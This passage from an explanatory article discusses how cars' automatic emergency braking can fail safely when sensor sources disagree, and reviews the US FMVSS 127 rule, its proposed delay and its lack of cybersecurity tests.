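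Turning off the suspect function avoids needless braking but also removes protection. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates that AEB halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. Some attackers also want the function switched off, and a few contradictory messages were enough to do this in the hacked Jeep.

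A gentler fallback is to slow down and keep a longer gap as soon as two sources disagree, while both brakes remain available. Suppose the car in the braking example had already slowed from 20 to 15 m/s because of an earlier disagreement. Detecting the dead brake would still take 0.82 seconds at a threshold of 2 metres, but the car would then have 37.8 metres left and need only 18.8 to stop. The spare distance would grow from 30 centimetres to 19 metres. Each false alarm would slow the journey, which is a much smaller drawback than an emergency stop. An attacker could still exploit this fallback to slow traffic down.

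The response can then depend on the strength of the evidence. A small disagreement justifies a lower speed and a message to the driver. Full braking should require a trusted sensor to detect an obstacle. If the brake fails, the backup should engage at once, because the decision to stop has already been made.

### The American rule on automatic braking

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, issued FMVSS 127, a rule that sets minimum standards for automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

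The original automatic emergency braking deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date still stands because the change is only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA justified the delay by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

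The delay concerns how well AEB must perform. Nearly all new American vehicles up to 10,000 pounds already have some form of it under a voluntary agreement. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes that agreement as complete. An attack on AEB would therefore have many targets regardless of the deadline.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out three test procedures for automatic emergency braking (AEB), none of which includes an attacker. They test braking for a vehicle ahead, braking for pedestrians, and false activation, which is braking when there is no danger. The rule's table of contents has no heading on cybersecurity. A car whose AEB gets its distances from the same data as its driver assistant could pass all three tests, because those data are accurate during the tests.

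The requirement that the car detect a malfunction in its AEB and alert the driver comes closer. The November proposal adds procedures for checking that the car does this. The manufacturer's malfunction check should reveal a disconnected or obstructed sensor, but it could miss data that an attacker has made to look normal unless it compares independent sources, as in the braking example.

The regulator is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. This data would help designers of security checks too, since a threshold low enough to catch an attack in time may also make the car brake unnecessarily.
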